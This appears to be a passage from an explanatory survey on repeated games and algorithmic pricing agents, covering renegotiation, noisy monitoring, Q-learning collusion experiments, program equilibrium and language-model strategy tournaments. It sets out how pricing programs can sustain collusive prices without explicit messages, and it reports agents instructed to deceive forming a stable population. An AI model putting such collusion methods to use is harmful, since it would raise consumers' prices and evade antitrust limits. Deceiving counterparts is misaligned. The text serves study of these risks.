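Suppose one shop has undercut the other and both are due to post Slash tomorrow. Neither can gain by posting something else on its own, but each would earn 10 instead of −4 if they agreed to skip the punishment and post High. Grim trigger has the same weakness, since it leaves both shops earning 6 a day when they could earn 10. The threat of punishment no longer deters a shop that can expect to be forgiven.

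Farrell and Maskin developed this objection in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), arguing that it is inconsistent to assume that players can agree on a good equilibrium at the start but cannot do so again after a deviation. Bernheim and Ray independently reached the same basic condition in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games* (1989). A review of van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) points out the strangeness of the usual threats, in which the victim punishes the deviator only because the deviator would otherwise punish the victim.

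Ray (2006) gives an example in lecture notes also titled *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*. Two players play a stage game twice. It has one equilibrium that pays each of them 3 and another that pays each 1. They could also earn 4 each, but either could then get 5 by deviating. Suppose they plan to play the better equilibrium in the second round if neither deviates in the first, and the worse one if someone does. A deviator gains 1 now and loses 2 later, so sufficiently patient players can earn 4 each in the first round. But if they can talk again before the second round, they are unlikely to settle for 1 each when they could have 3. Without that threat, they can't sustain the payoff of 4 in the first round, so being able to renegotiate leaves both worse off.

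Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect equilibrium *weakly renegotiation-proof* if no situation it can lead to is worse for both players than another it can lead to. Grim trigger and the Slash plan both fail this test. Posting Low every day passes, because the players do the same thing whatever happens. The test therefore rules out some threats without guaranteeing a good outcome.

Cooperation can pass the test if punishment benefits the player that carries it out. In the two-price game, an undercutter can do penance by posting High for one day while its rival posts Low, after which both return to High. The rival earns 15 that day, so it has no incentive to forgive, while the undercutter earns 2. A player that undercuts therefore gains 5 that day and loses 8 the next, so the plan deters undercutting when δ is at least 5/8. The undercutter accepts the penance if δ is at least 1/2, because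 refusing would earn it 4 more today but cost it 8 tomorrow, when the penance starts again.

The threshold of 5/8 is higher than grim trigger's 5/9, but the sellers can lower it to 5/9 by using a random draw that both can see. After each day of penance, the draw gives a one-in-five chance that the penance lasts another day. According to Farrell and Maskin, van Damme showed that mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can withstand renegotiation at every discount factor at which some threat can sustain it.

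They call this result atypical, and their examples of competing firms show why. A punishment gives the deviator's rival no reason to forgive only if the rival earns at least as much as before while the deviator earns less. When two firms choose how much to produce, the rival can do this by producing more while the deviator produces less. Patient firms can then share the full monopoly profit, provided each gets more than a ninth of it. When the firms sell identical goods and choose prices, the deviator can undercut any predictable price at which the rival makes money, so the rival must randomise its price, and each firm must get almost a third of the monopoly profit. An equal split is still possible in both cases.

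In one variant of stone, scissors, paper, Farrell and Maskin found that only the one-shot equilibrium payoffs survive renegotiation. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) showed that such games are exceptional, because in almost every finite two-player game, patient players have a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium that cannot be changed to make both better off. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) found a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's proof of the general conditions and gave a correct proof with slightly more demanding conditions. The penance plan does not depend on that proof, because the calculations above check it directly.

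Other economists have questioned whether players would forgive so readily. A new agreement needs its own threats, which may be just as unpleasant as the punishment the players want to escape. As Farrell and Maskin describe it, Pearce's version of the test therefore rejects a punishment only if some other arrangement is better for both players even at its worst moment. Under this version, the loss from renegotiation disappears as δ approaches 1.

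DeMarzo treats the original plan as a social norm that any player can insist on restoring at any time, so forgiveness has to benefit everyone at every later point as well. Asheim uses a similar idea to explain why players may be afraid to forgive. Suppose two shops agree to skip a punishment. One of them can then cheat on the new agreement and insist on going back to the norm. Both shops deviated from the norm when they skipped the punishment, and under the norm simultaneous deviations go unpunished, so the cheat escapes. The other shop should therefore be wary of agreeing to skip the punishment.

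If renegotiation requires an explicit proposal, players can also deter each other from suggesting forgiveness by responding with a move to an equilibrium that harms the proposer and rewards the player that refuses. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* models such proposals directly and finds that renegotiation-proof outcomes always exist.

These replies differ on what happens to the old plan when players discuss a new one. Farrell and Maskin assume that the old plan loses all force once everyone prefers a different one. DeMarzo and Asheim assume that players can still fall back on it. The payoffs don't determine which assumption is right, and the answer could well differ between two managers who know each other and two programs that have not interacted before.

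### Agents that cannot talk

Farrell and Maskin's objection applies when players "can communicate" after a deviation. Ray describes the opposite case, in which players discuss how to proceed and then "turn off all conversation", so that each expects the other to carry out any punishment. Two pricing programs that exchange only prices seem to fit this description. Neither can propose calling off the punishment, and each does best to carry it out if it expects the other to do so.

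A shop can, however, use its price to propose a return to cooperation. Suppose grim trigger has left both shops at Low. One of them could post High for a day in the hope that its rival will follow. This costs it 4, because it earns 2 instead of 6. If the rival follows and both stay at High, the shop gains 4 on every later day, which is worth 36 in total at δ = 0.9. The attempt is worthwhile if the shop thinks the chance of success is more than one in nine. In a grim-trigger equilibrium that chance is zero, since each shop knows the other will stay at Low. But a shop that is unsure of its rival's rule may well try it, and a rival that expects such attempts has less reason to fear being punished for undercutting.

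The owners may be able to negotiate even if their programs cannot. Two laboratories whose programs have flooded a shared server can agree to reset both. Competing shops would break the law by agreeing to restore high prices, but either owner could reset its own program and hope the other did the same. Whether a threat can be renegotiated away therefore depends on who can change the agents' behaviour, as well as on what messages the agents can exchange.

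Not communicating also has a drawback for the agents. Farrell and Maskin point out that economists usually expect players in a repeated game to choose one of the better equilibria, and that this seems to assume the players negotiate before play begins. In Ray's version, the players can stop communicating because they have already negotiated. Two programs that have never exchanged a message may be unable to talk each other out of a punishment, but they also haven't agreed on the high price that the punishment is supposed to protect.

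## Noticing a deviation and knowing who made it

Every plan described so far begins with one player noticing that another has deviated. In the two-price game this is easy, because each shop reads the price its rival posted the day before. If a shop could see neither that price nor its effects, it could not respond to an undercut, and its rival could undercut every day without risk.

In game theory, *monitoring* is what players can observe of one another's past actions. Monitoring is *perfect* when everyone sees every action, as the two pricing programs do. With *imperfect public* monitoring, everyone sees the same noisy signal. For example, two laboratories whose programs share a server see the same response time. A slow response may be caused by one program flooding the server or by a backup running.

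With *private* monitoring, each player has a noisy signal that the others can't see. Suppose two software suppliers use agents to negotiate discounts with each customer in a private chat. Each supplier knows only its own sales, and a poor week may mean its rival is giving secret discounts or customers are short of money. *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2011) credits the human version of this example to the economist George Stigler, who described it in 1964.

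### Price wars without cheating

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies how a cartel could police itself when demand is uncertain. The firms in its model choose how much to produce and see only the market price (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021, *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*). A low price may mean that a rival produced too much or that demand was weak. Either way, if the price falls below some threshold, the firms start a temporary price war.

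The same idea works in the two-price game. Suppose the shops can no longer see each other's prices, but both see a daily report on demand, which is either good or bad. The report is bad with probability 0.1 if both post High and 0.6 if one undercuts. The profits in the table are now averages over good and bad days, so a shop cannot work out its rival's price from one day's takings. Both shops post High until a bad report arrives, then post Low for T days regardless of what the reports are, and then return to High.

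During a war neither shop can gain by departing from the rule, because Low is the best reply to Low and the reports don't matter. On a High day, a shop that undercuts gains 5 but raises the chance of a war by 0.5. To see whether that is worthwhile at δ = 0.9, let C be the total discounted profit from the start of a High day, over and above what the shop would earn from Low for ever. A High day adds 4 to this total, and a war delays everything after it by T days, which costs (1 − 0.9ᵀ)C. So

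C = 4 + 0.9[C − 0.1(1 − 0.9ᵀ)C],

and undercutting does not pay if

5 ≤ 0.9 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.9ᵀ)C.

The right-hand side is 4.73 for a four-day war and 5.39 for a five-day war, so the shortest war that deters undercutting is T = 5. C is then about 29.2, and the average profit is 6 + 0.1 × 29.2, or about 8.92 a day instead of 10. A longer war would also deter undercutting, but it would reduce the average profit further. Under grim trigger, the first bad report would end cooperation for good, and the average would fall to about 8.11.

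A bad report arrives after ten High days on average and sets off five days of war, so the shops spend a third of their time at war even though neither ever undercuts. Each shop can work out that its rival had no reason to cheat and that the report was bad luck. They still have to go to war, because undercutting would be profitable if they excused bad reports.

A price war therefore doesn't prove that anyone deviated. A spell of low prices doesn't prove that collusion has failed either, since price wars make the high prices possible. The absence of a war is only weak evidence that nobody deviated, because four in ten undercuts still produce a good report.

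### Telling the players apart

Greater patience does not remove the cost of these mistaken wars. Undercutting gains a shop 5 and raises the chance of a war by 0.5, so to deter it, a war must cost the shop at least 10, discounted to today. Honest shops still face a 0.1 chance of war on every High day, which costs them at least 1 a day on average. If both shops fight after bad reports, neither can average more than 9, however close δ is to 1.

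*Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1990) gives a general method for analysing repeated games in which players see only imperfect signals of each other's actions. The method divides a game into today's actions and the future payoffs that follow each possible signal. A set of payoffs is *self-generating* if each one can be produced by some actions today followed by future payoffs that are also in the set, without anyone gaining by acting differently today. Every payoff in such a set is an equilibrium payoff, because the same step can be repeated on every later day.

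They also found that the future payoffs can be limited to extreme ones, which they call the "bang-bang" property. In the two-price game, payoffs of 6 and 9 are enough if both shops can see the same random draw. After a bad report at δ = 0.9, the shops switch to Low for ever with probability 0.37 and otherwise carry on as if the report had been good. This gives them exactly 9 each, and they need not count the days of a price war. Pearce and colleagues also gave a step-by-step way to compute all the equilibrium payoffs in games of this kind.

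The shops lose this 1 a day because a bad report is equally likely whichever of them undercut, so they cannot punish only the culprit. If the report also contained evidence of who undercut, such as which shop had gained customers, the shops could shift future profit from the suspect to its rival, and a mistaken accusation would mostly move profit between them. Sugaya credits Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) with extending the folk theorem to noisy public signals. Their theorem requires signals that distinguish one player's deviations from another's, at least statistically. With such signals, patient shops can get as close to 10 each as they like.

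Frequent repricing brings δ close to 1, as noted earlier, but it also reduces what a shop can learn in each round. A shop that reprices every minute learns little about its rival from one minute's sales. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derived a limit on the strength of players' incentives that depends on both discounting and the precision of monitoring. Shorter rounds may therefore not make collusion any easier if deviations are hard to see.

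### When each player sees something different

With a public signal, both shops at least know when a price war should start. Suppose instead that each shop gets its own report, which its rival cannot see, and that both are following the five-day rule. If shop A gets a bad report, it knows that B has not undercut, probably got a good report, and will therefore post High tomorrow. If A posted Low, it would be undercutting a cooperative rival, which the rule is supposed to make unprofitable. So A would rather ignore the report. B would do the same in A's place, and if both ignore bad reports, nobody punishes undercutting.

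Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, argues that these games are mathematically difficult because the players lack common information. Letting players announce what they have seen can address this by making private information public. Sugaya points out that this doesn't help competing firms when antitrust law prohibits them from communicating. Other results assume that the signals are almost perfect or almost public, so that each player can be fairly sure the others saw the same thing.

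Sugaya proved that the folk theorem generally holds without either assumption and without announcements, if each player can receive enough different signals. In the two-price game, eight possible levels of sales for each shop would be enough. The proof divides the game into long phases, and each player has a generous way and a harsh way of playing a phase. At the start of a phase, a player does equally well with either, whatever the others have seen, so it doesn't have to guess what they believe. Its choice affects the next player's payoff, and it can choose the harsh way more often after seeing evidence that that player has cheated.

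The theorem shows that private signals do not rule out cooperation among patient players, but the strategies are very complicated. The players pass messages through their actions in the middle of a phase, and the full argument has 53 sections. The players are also indifferent between being generous and harsh, so they gain nothing by choosing as the plan requires. Tit-for-tat had the same problem at δ = 5/8. Independent programs seem unlikely to arrive at strategies like these by trial and error.

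### Q-learning with a noisy signal

Price wars triggered by a public signal are much simpler, and Calzolari and colleagues tested whether Q-learning programs could learn to use them. Two identical programs chose how much to produce. The market price was a random demand level, either 290 or 310, minus their combined output. In competition, each would produce 100 units and earn an average of 10,000 a round, while in a perfect cartel each would produce 75 and earn an average of 11,250.

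Each program based its output only on the previous round's price, and about a third of the possible prices left the rival's output uncertain. The researchers ran 1,000 pairs, each until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. This typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds. They measured profit on a scale where 0 per cent is competition and 100 per cent is a perfect cartel. They also repeated the experiment with steady demand and with programs that could see each other's output.

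| What the programs saw | Steady demand | Fluctuating demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms' last outputs | 84.2% | 79.7% |
| The last market price only | 89.6% | 76.3% |

With steady demand, the price reveals the rival's output exactly, so the programs in the lower left cell did not lack information. They may have done best because they had fewer situations to learn about. Fluctuating demand reduced profit by 4.4 points when the programs saw each other's output and by 13.4 points when they saw only the price. Calzolari and colleagues attribute the difference, about 9 points, to imperfect monitoring.

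A program that remembers only one price cannot track how long a price war has lasted. On average, the programs responded to a low price by producing more, but not enough to keep the price that low. The price therefore rose a little, the next response was milder, and output gradually returned to its earlier level. When the researchers forced one program to produce more, its rival also raised its output. The rival's increase was larger when demand was low, because the resulting price was then too low for weak demand alone to explain. The programs' response to low prices also led to price wars after weak demand, even when neither program had deviated.

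The rival's response is hard to explain as ordinary competition. In this market, a firm that cares only about its profit in the next round should produce half a unit less for every extra unit it expects from its rival, but these programs produced more.

When demand was noisier, with five levels from 250 to 350, profit was still 72 per cent of the way to a perfect cartel's, compared with 84 per cent for programs that could see each other's output. With four firms and the original demand levels, it was 67 per cent. A longer memory did not help. Programs that remembered three prices reached only 64.5 per cent, probably because they had many more situations to learn about.

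The researchers also paired each trained program with a new partner and turned off its random experiments. Profit fell from 75 to about 40 per cent, then rose above 60 per cent within a few thousand rounds as the programs adapted. Much of what they had learned evidently depended on the partner they had trained with.

### Strangers and new names

An agent on a marketplace may face a different counterpart every day, so it may never get the chance to punish one that undercuts it. Other agents can punish the offender instead, which economists call *community enforcement*. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) traces the theory to Kandori (1992) and Ellison (1994). In its simplest form, punishment spreads by contagion. An agent whose counterpart posts Low will post Low to everyone from then on, so it doesn't need to know who anyone is.

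Suppose four agents are paired at random each day to play the two-price game. After one of them undercuts, it and its victim both post Low the next day. Two times in three, they are paired with the other two agents, so the undercutter earns another 15 and all four post Low from then on. Otherwise they meet each other, and the other two stay at High for another day. This contagion deters undercutting when δ is at least about 0.73, compared with 5/9 for grim trigger against a fixed partner. The victim is willing to spread the punishment because posting Low pays more the next day whichever agent it meets, and that gain outweighs the later losses.

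In a larger group, the punishment takes longer to reach everyone. The number of agents posting Low can at most double each day, so reaching a group of 1,000 takes at least ten days. A patient victim may then prefer to accept its loss rather than start a general collapse, which would make the threat empty. Kandori's contagious punishments work only for some payoffs. Ellison found that if players use a random draw that everyone can see to moderate the punishment, patient players can cooperate in any prisoner's dilemma, and that this cooperation can survive small amounts of noise. Under the simple rule above, a single accidental Low eventually spreads to everyone.

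If agents have names and public records, the others can punish an offender without punishing anyone else, unless the offender can return under a new name. Friedman and Resnick studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). Nobody can tell a returning offender from a newcomer, so the community cannot treat the offender any worse than it treats newcomers. It can still deter cheating by making all newcomers "pay their dues".

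The penance plan from the previous section works as dues if every newcomer posts High on its first day while its partner posts Low. An agent that undercuts and changes its name then loses as much as one that does penance, so the threshold is again 5/8. Honest newcomers also lose this amount. Friedman and Resnick found that no equilibrium in their model sustains significantly more cooperation than one with dues. An entry fee also works and lets others trust newcomers at once, but it keeps out agents that expect to earn little. In the two-price game at δ = 0.9, the fee would have to be at least 5.56.

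A program can change its name with almost no effort unless someone prevents it. Reid and colleagues, who examine agents that deal with unknown counterparties across organisations, list identity standards for agents among the infrastructure still missing.

Suppose an owner runs 50 copies of an agent under separate names. If each name has its own record, one copy can undercut and disappear while the other 49 keep their good records. If the record belongs to the owner, one undercut puts all 50 relationships at risk. This deters undercutting more strongly, but a single fault, or an impostor using the owner's name, also does much more damage. Copies that share what they observe can also punish faster, since an agent that cheats one of them can face punishment from all of them the next day.

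Restarting a program can erase its memory while leaving its name and record unchanged. A program that restarts in the middle of a five-day price war may return to High too soon. One that was due to do a day of penance may post Low instead, which its rival will take as a refusal to do it. Remembering only the last price helps the Q-learning programs here, because they can infer from it how harshly to continue punishing.

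### Keeping the same partner

In theory, agents that keep the same partner should sustain high prices more easily because they can punish each other directly. Arslan and colleagues tested this with four agents, each combining a small language model with a Q-learning table that in effect set the price. The agents traded in pairs for 8,000 rounds. In half the runs they kept the same partner throughout, and in the other half they were randomly re-paired about every 50 rounds. The researchers also varied whether agents could see their rival's prices and whether they could exchange messages, which gave eight combinations with five runs of each.

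Keeping the same partner raised profits in all twenty paired comparisons. The average increase over training was 0.27 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35) on a scale from 0 for competition to 1 for monopoly. This was the main result the researchers had registered in advance.

The increase did not depend on punishment. When the agents could not see their rival's prices, they could not react to a price cut, yet profits averaged 0.53 with a fixed partner and 0.23 with changing ones. By the end of training, the gap had grown to 0.52. When prices were visible, the gap at the end was only 0.15, which could have been due to chance. Arslan and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but the difference is large. The high prices were mostly not an equilibrium either. In 80 per cent of the tests on fixed partners with hidden prices,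 a price cut raised profit immediately and met no response.

The researchers' preferred explanation is *spontaneous coupling*. When two learners keep meeting, one may try a high price while the other is pricing high. Both then earn well and raise their estimates of what high prices earn. Their prices can drift up together without either reacting to the other. Coupling should therefore depend on which partners an agent meets. In a simpler version with only the Q-learning table, the difference disappeared when there were just two agents, who would meet again however often they were re-paired. But only about half of the researchers' predictions about coupling were right even about the direction of the effect. Another possibility is that an agent with several partners learns to respond to their average behaviour, which is more competitive.

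Arslan and colleagues also ran forced-deviation tests with visible prices, making one agent cut its price and measuring its rival's response. Unlike a firm choosing its output, a seller that sets prices may follow a rival's cut simply because a lower price now earns more. The researchers therefore subtracted the response of a seller that cared only about its immediate profit, which accounted for a third to a half of the apparent punishment in tests where the rival could detect the cut. It was not clear from the remainder whether fixed partners punish more than changing ones, and the test had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of the size the researchers considered important.

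This measure is narrower than Tran and Yu's, which counts any response that makes a price cut unprofitable. It subtracts the ordinary competitive reaction to show whether the agents learned something beyond competition. But that reaction can also deter a cut, so the measure doesn't show whether the cut would have been profitable.

The researchers also tested language models with no extra training, which set prices from a prompt containing their recent history. When the prompt left out the rival's price, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters earned 0.38 and 0.55 more, on the same scale, with a fixed partner than with changing partners. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, two other open models, set high prices with both fixed and changing partners. The Qwen result is weak evidence about punishment, because the rival's price could be calculated exactly from each model's own sales,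 so the model could have responded to a price cut even though the prompt did not mention one.

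## What changes when the players are programs

The theory described so far assumes that players have unlimited memory and computing power, see one another's past actions but not their strategies, and can reconsider after every round. A program, however, may have very little memory, its rivals may be able to read its code, and it follows the same rule until its owner changes it.

### Strategies as small machines

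A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies an action, and the rival's action determines the next state. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat need only two states each.

| Strategy | State | Posts | Next state if rival posts High | Next state if rival posts Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1 (start) | High | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | Low | 2 | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 (start) | High | 1 | 2 |
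| | 2 | Low | 1 | 2 |

The machines differ in only one transition. If the rival posts High when the machine is in state 2, tit-for-tat returns to state 1, while grim trigger stays in state 2.

Limited machines can sometimes cooperate where unlimited players cannot. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, credit Neyman (1985), among others, with showing that players with limited resources can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. In the 365-day contract, for example, suppose each owner chooses a machine before the first day and cannot change it, and nobody discounts. A machine facing grim trigger sees High every day until it undercuts. If it returns to an earlier state before undercutting, it repeats the same loop for the rest of the contract. So a machine with *m* states either undercuts by day *m* or never does.

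Undercutting gains a shop 5 that day and loses it 4 on each remaining day, so it is profitable only on day 364 or 365. A machine with 363 states or fewer cannot count enough days to start undercutting that late. If both owners are restricted to such machines, two grim triggers are a Nash equilibrium, and both shops post High through day 365.

Ordinary software can easily count to 365, which takes only nine bits of memory, and it can usually look up the date. The argument is more relevant to programs whose choices depend on very little information, such as the Q-learning programs that condition only on the previous round. These programs cannot distinguish the last day of a contract from any other day.

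Abreu and Rubinstein (1988) studied owners who prefer the smaller of two machines that earn the same, but never give up profit to save a state. This preference rules out a pair of grim triggers. While both shops post High, neither machine ever reaches state 2, so each owner can delete it. That leaves a one-state machine that always posts High and earns the same 10 a day. But once one owner has done this, the other can undercut without being punished.

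A punishment survives only if the machines use it when nobody has deviated. Suppose both shops have a three-state machine that posts Low for two days and then High for as long as the rival does. The machine starts over if the rival undercuts it or posts High during the two Low days. When δ is above about 0.72, the best reply to this machine is to post Low twice and then High forever, and no machine with fewer than three states can do that. The two machines are therefore in equilibrium, but the shops have to begin with two days of punishment. At δ = 0.9, they average 9.24 a day instead of 10.

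According to *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (2010), the equilibrium payoffs in Abreu and Rubinstein's model are only part of the set that the folk theorem allows. The paper also proves that if memory has a real cost and players can choose their machines at random, the equilibrium payoffs include the full set of feasible and individually rational payoffs as the cost falls towards 0.

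Few owners count the states in their programs, but trained programs may face a similar pressure. If a program's partner never deviates during training, nothing in the training preserves the program's response to a deviation.

### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

The folk theorems establish that equilibria exist, but a programmer still has to find one. This is manageable for two players, and Littman and Stone (2005) used the ideas behind the folk theorem to design an algorithm for it. Roughly, the algorithm computes each player's minmax value, picks a feasible outcome that gives both players more, and adds the threat of punishment to deter deviation.

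*The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs and colleagues, 2010) argues that finding an equilibrium of a repeated game becomes hard with three or more players. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game is known to be *PPAD-complete*, which means that it is as hard as any problem in a large class for which nobody knows a fast general method. The paper shows how to turn any one-shot game into a repeated game with one extra player, such that even an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game reveals an approximate equilibrium of the original. A fast method for repeated games would therefore be a fast method for one-shot games too.

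With a third player, two punishers may need to coordinate their random choices. Suppose three programs each choose door A or door B, and two of them are punishing the third, which earns 0 if both punishers choose its door and 1 otherwise. If each punisher tosses its own coin, both choose the third program's door a quarter of the time, and it earns 0.75 on average. If they share a coin that the third program cannot see, both choose its door half the time, and it earns only 0.5 on average. But all three programs see every move, so it is not obvious how the punishers could hide a shared coin from the third.

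Halpern and colleagues accept the proof but dispute the conclusion. They assume that players can remember the results of earlier computations, and that a deviator can only use strategies it could compute in a reasonable time. Under these assumptions, they show that an approximate equilibrium that relies on encryption can be found quickly. In this equilibrium, the players first follow a fixed sequence of actions. If one of them deviates, the others use their next moves to exchange a secret random number, encoded so that the deviator cannot work it out. They use that number to generate the same "coin tosses" and punish the deviator for ever.

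They also give an approximately subgame-perfect version, in which each punishment lasts for a limited time. This version replaces the encryption keys regularly, because for any published key some program happens to contain the matching secret, even if nobody knows how to find it.

Both sides' theorems can be true because they describe different players. Halpern and colleagues' assumptions seem closer to real software, which has memory and limited computing power. Their punishers communicate only through their moves in the game, so a ban on messages would not stop them. However, they all need the same protocol installed beforehand. Neither result concerns whether programs that learn by trial and error would reach such an equilibrium.

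Even when a player knows its opponent's program, there may be no computable best reply to it. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) deals with games in which this is true of some program when players care about their long-run average payoff.

### Programs that read each other's code

Suppose the two shops compete for only one day, so neither can punish the other tomorrow. Each owner submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it posts a price. Tennenholtz (2004) called a Nash equilibrium of this game a *program equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, neither owner can gain by submitting a different program if the other owner's program stays the same.

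His example is a program that posts High if the rival's code is identical to its own and Low otherwise. Two copies both post High and earn 10. An owner who submits anything else faces Low and earns at most 6, so nobody gains by switching. The deviation here is submitting a different program, and the punishment comes in the same round, so the value of δ does not matter.

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for such games. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, state that if players randomise independently, program equilibria can produce exactly those payoffs that are feasible and give every player at least its minmax value. A single round between programs that can read each other's code thus allows much the same range of outcomes as an endless game between patient players.

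Comparing text is a fragile way to recognise a cooperative program, though. If one owner adds a blank space to the code, the two programs no longer match and both post Low. Two groups that independently had the same idea would almost certainly write different code, so their programs would punish each other even though both were designed to cooperate.

### Cooperation by proof

One remedy is to look at what the rival's program will do instead of how its code is written. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) analyse DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", a program from Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022). In the two-price game, DupocBot looks for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the rival's program will post High against it. It posts High if it finds one and Low otherwise.

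Two copies both post High if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each does so only if it can first prove that the other will, which seems to require an endless chain of proofs about proofs. The reason is *Löb's theorem*, a 1955 result in logic. It states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P.

Let P be the statement that the two copies post High against each other. If P has a short enough proof, both copies will find it and post High, which makes P true. This reasoning works within the formal system, so the system can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P, and the programs find that proof. Critch and colleagues showed that the argument still works when proofs have a maximum length.

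DupocBot also never posts High against a program that posts Low, provided the formal system proves only true statements. This protection depends on its default of posting Low. CupodBot is the same program with High and Low exchanged, so it posts High unless it finds a proof that the rival will post Low. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when the two meet, DupocBot posts Low and CupodBot posts High. They must post opposite prices because the programs are mirror images, and DupocBot must be the one posting Low because it never posts High against Low.

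However, proof searches of this kind are impractical to run. Duclaux and colleagues established what their programs do by proving theorems about them. The proofs take up about 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics, mostly written by language models. The outcomes of some pairings are still unknown, because a program would have to prove that another program's search fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof would be short enough. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network.

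### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also find out what its rival will do by running it. If both programs simply did this, each would run the other, which would run the first again, and neither would ever finish. The program in Oesterheld (2019), *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this problem by occasionally cooperating without looking. In the two-price game, it works like this:

1. With a small probability ε, post High and stop.
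2. Otherwise, run the rival's program, giving it this program's code to read.
3. Post whatever the rival's program posted in that run.

When two copies meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. The chain ends at each step with probability ε, so with ε = 0.1 it contains ten runs on average. The last program posts High, the one that ran it copies High, and so on back to the start, so both shops always post High.

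Now suppose the rival's owner submits some other program. However complicated it is, all that matters is the probability *q* that it posts High. The simulating program posts High with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*, so at ε = 0.1 the rival earns an average of

6.9 + 4*q* − 0.9*q*².

This rises from 6.9 for a program that always posts Low to 10 for one that always posts High, so the rival cannot gain by undercutting. The same is true for any ε up to 3/8.

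Oesterheld points out that the program resembles tit-for-tat. The thresholds also match, since 1 − ε plays the role of δ and ε = 3/8 therefore corresponds to tit-for-tat's threshold of 5/8. Each simulation is like an earlier round of an imaginary repeated game. The program treats rivals that behave the same way alike, whatever their code looks like, and a rival can be a neural network that nobody can interpret.

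The method breaks down with three players, because a program that simulates both of the others starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average, and each of those does the same. When ε is below 1/2, the number of simulations tends to grow, and the process may never end. Simulating only one rival, chosen at random, avoids this growth but creates a familiar monitoring problem. If the simulated rival defects, it may be cheating, or it may be punishing the third player for cheating in the rival's own simulation.

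Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program uses the list to determine its round in the imaginary game. To simulate each earlier round, it runs every program on the list with numbers deleted from the start, then responds to the resulting history. A program cannot detect whether it is in a simulation, just as players in an ordinary repeated game cannot tell whether a round is the last. With this method, programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its minmax value. Cooper and colleagues also proved that without shared random numbers, programs that work by simulation cannot achieve all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's folk theorem.

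### Language models as readers

Until recently, programs were poor at reading other programs. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which the entrants received each other's source code. The top three ignored it and played randomly. Language models can read code, so they might make program equilibrium practical.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tests how well models understand strategies by asking them whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against a rival that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly 88 per cent of the time with the programs' names hidden, and 84 per cent with every name in the code replaced by random characters. Newer models would probably do better. But this test does not show that a model can recognise a threat,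 because the correct answer is "yes" both for grim trigger and for a program that cooperates unconditionally.

Agents built on the open model Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds, and the two programs could read each other's code as they ran. Between stages, the agents could inspect the rival's last program and write a new one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs used the rival's code most in the first stage. After that, the agents moved towards short programs similar to tit-for-tat, which respond to the rival's past moves. This was possible because each stage was itself a repeated game, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the agents could sustain cooperation in a single round.

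The agents' instructions also mattered. Some were told to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some to deceive where it helped, and some only to maximise their payoff. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to calculate which type would spread if successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the agents told only to maximise their payoff displaced both other types.

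*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite one program in response to another's code. It reports success in simple coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, where players have less reason to cheat than in a prisoner's dilemma.

In Glass's game, players write their strategies in ordinary prose instead of code. One player has a sum of money and either splits it equally with the other or keeps it all, and later the roles are reversed. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both strategies and decides what the player with the money would do. Of nine strategies, the most successful was to share with anyone who would share in return. Always sharing came eighth, and always keeping the money came last.

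When two copies of the winning strategy meet, sharing with each other and taking from each other are both consistent with its wording. The model chose sharing, so the result depended on its judgement, whereas Löb's theorem resolves the same ambiguity for DupocBot. The second most successful strategy also took from players that were too generous to takers, much as players in the folk theorems punish those who fail to punish. With only nine strategies, the ranking may depend on which ones Glass included. The payoffs also favoured sharing, since receiving one share made up for giving about five.

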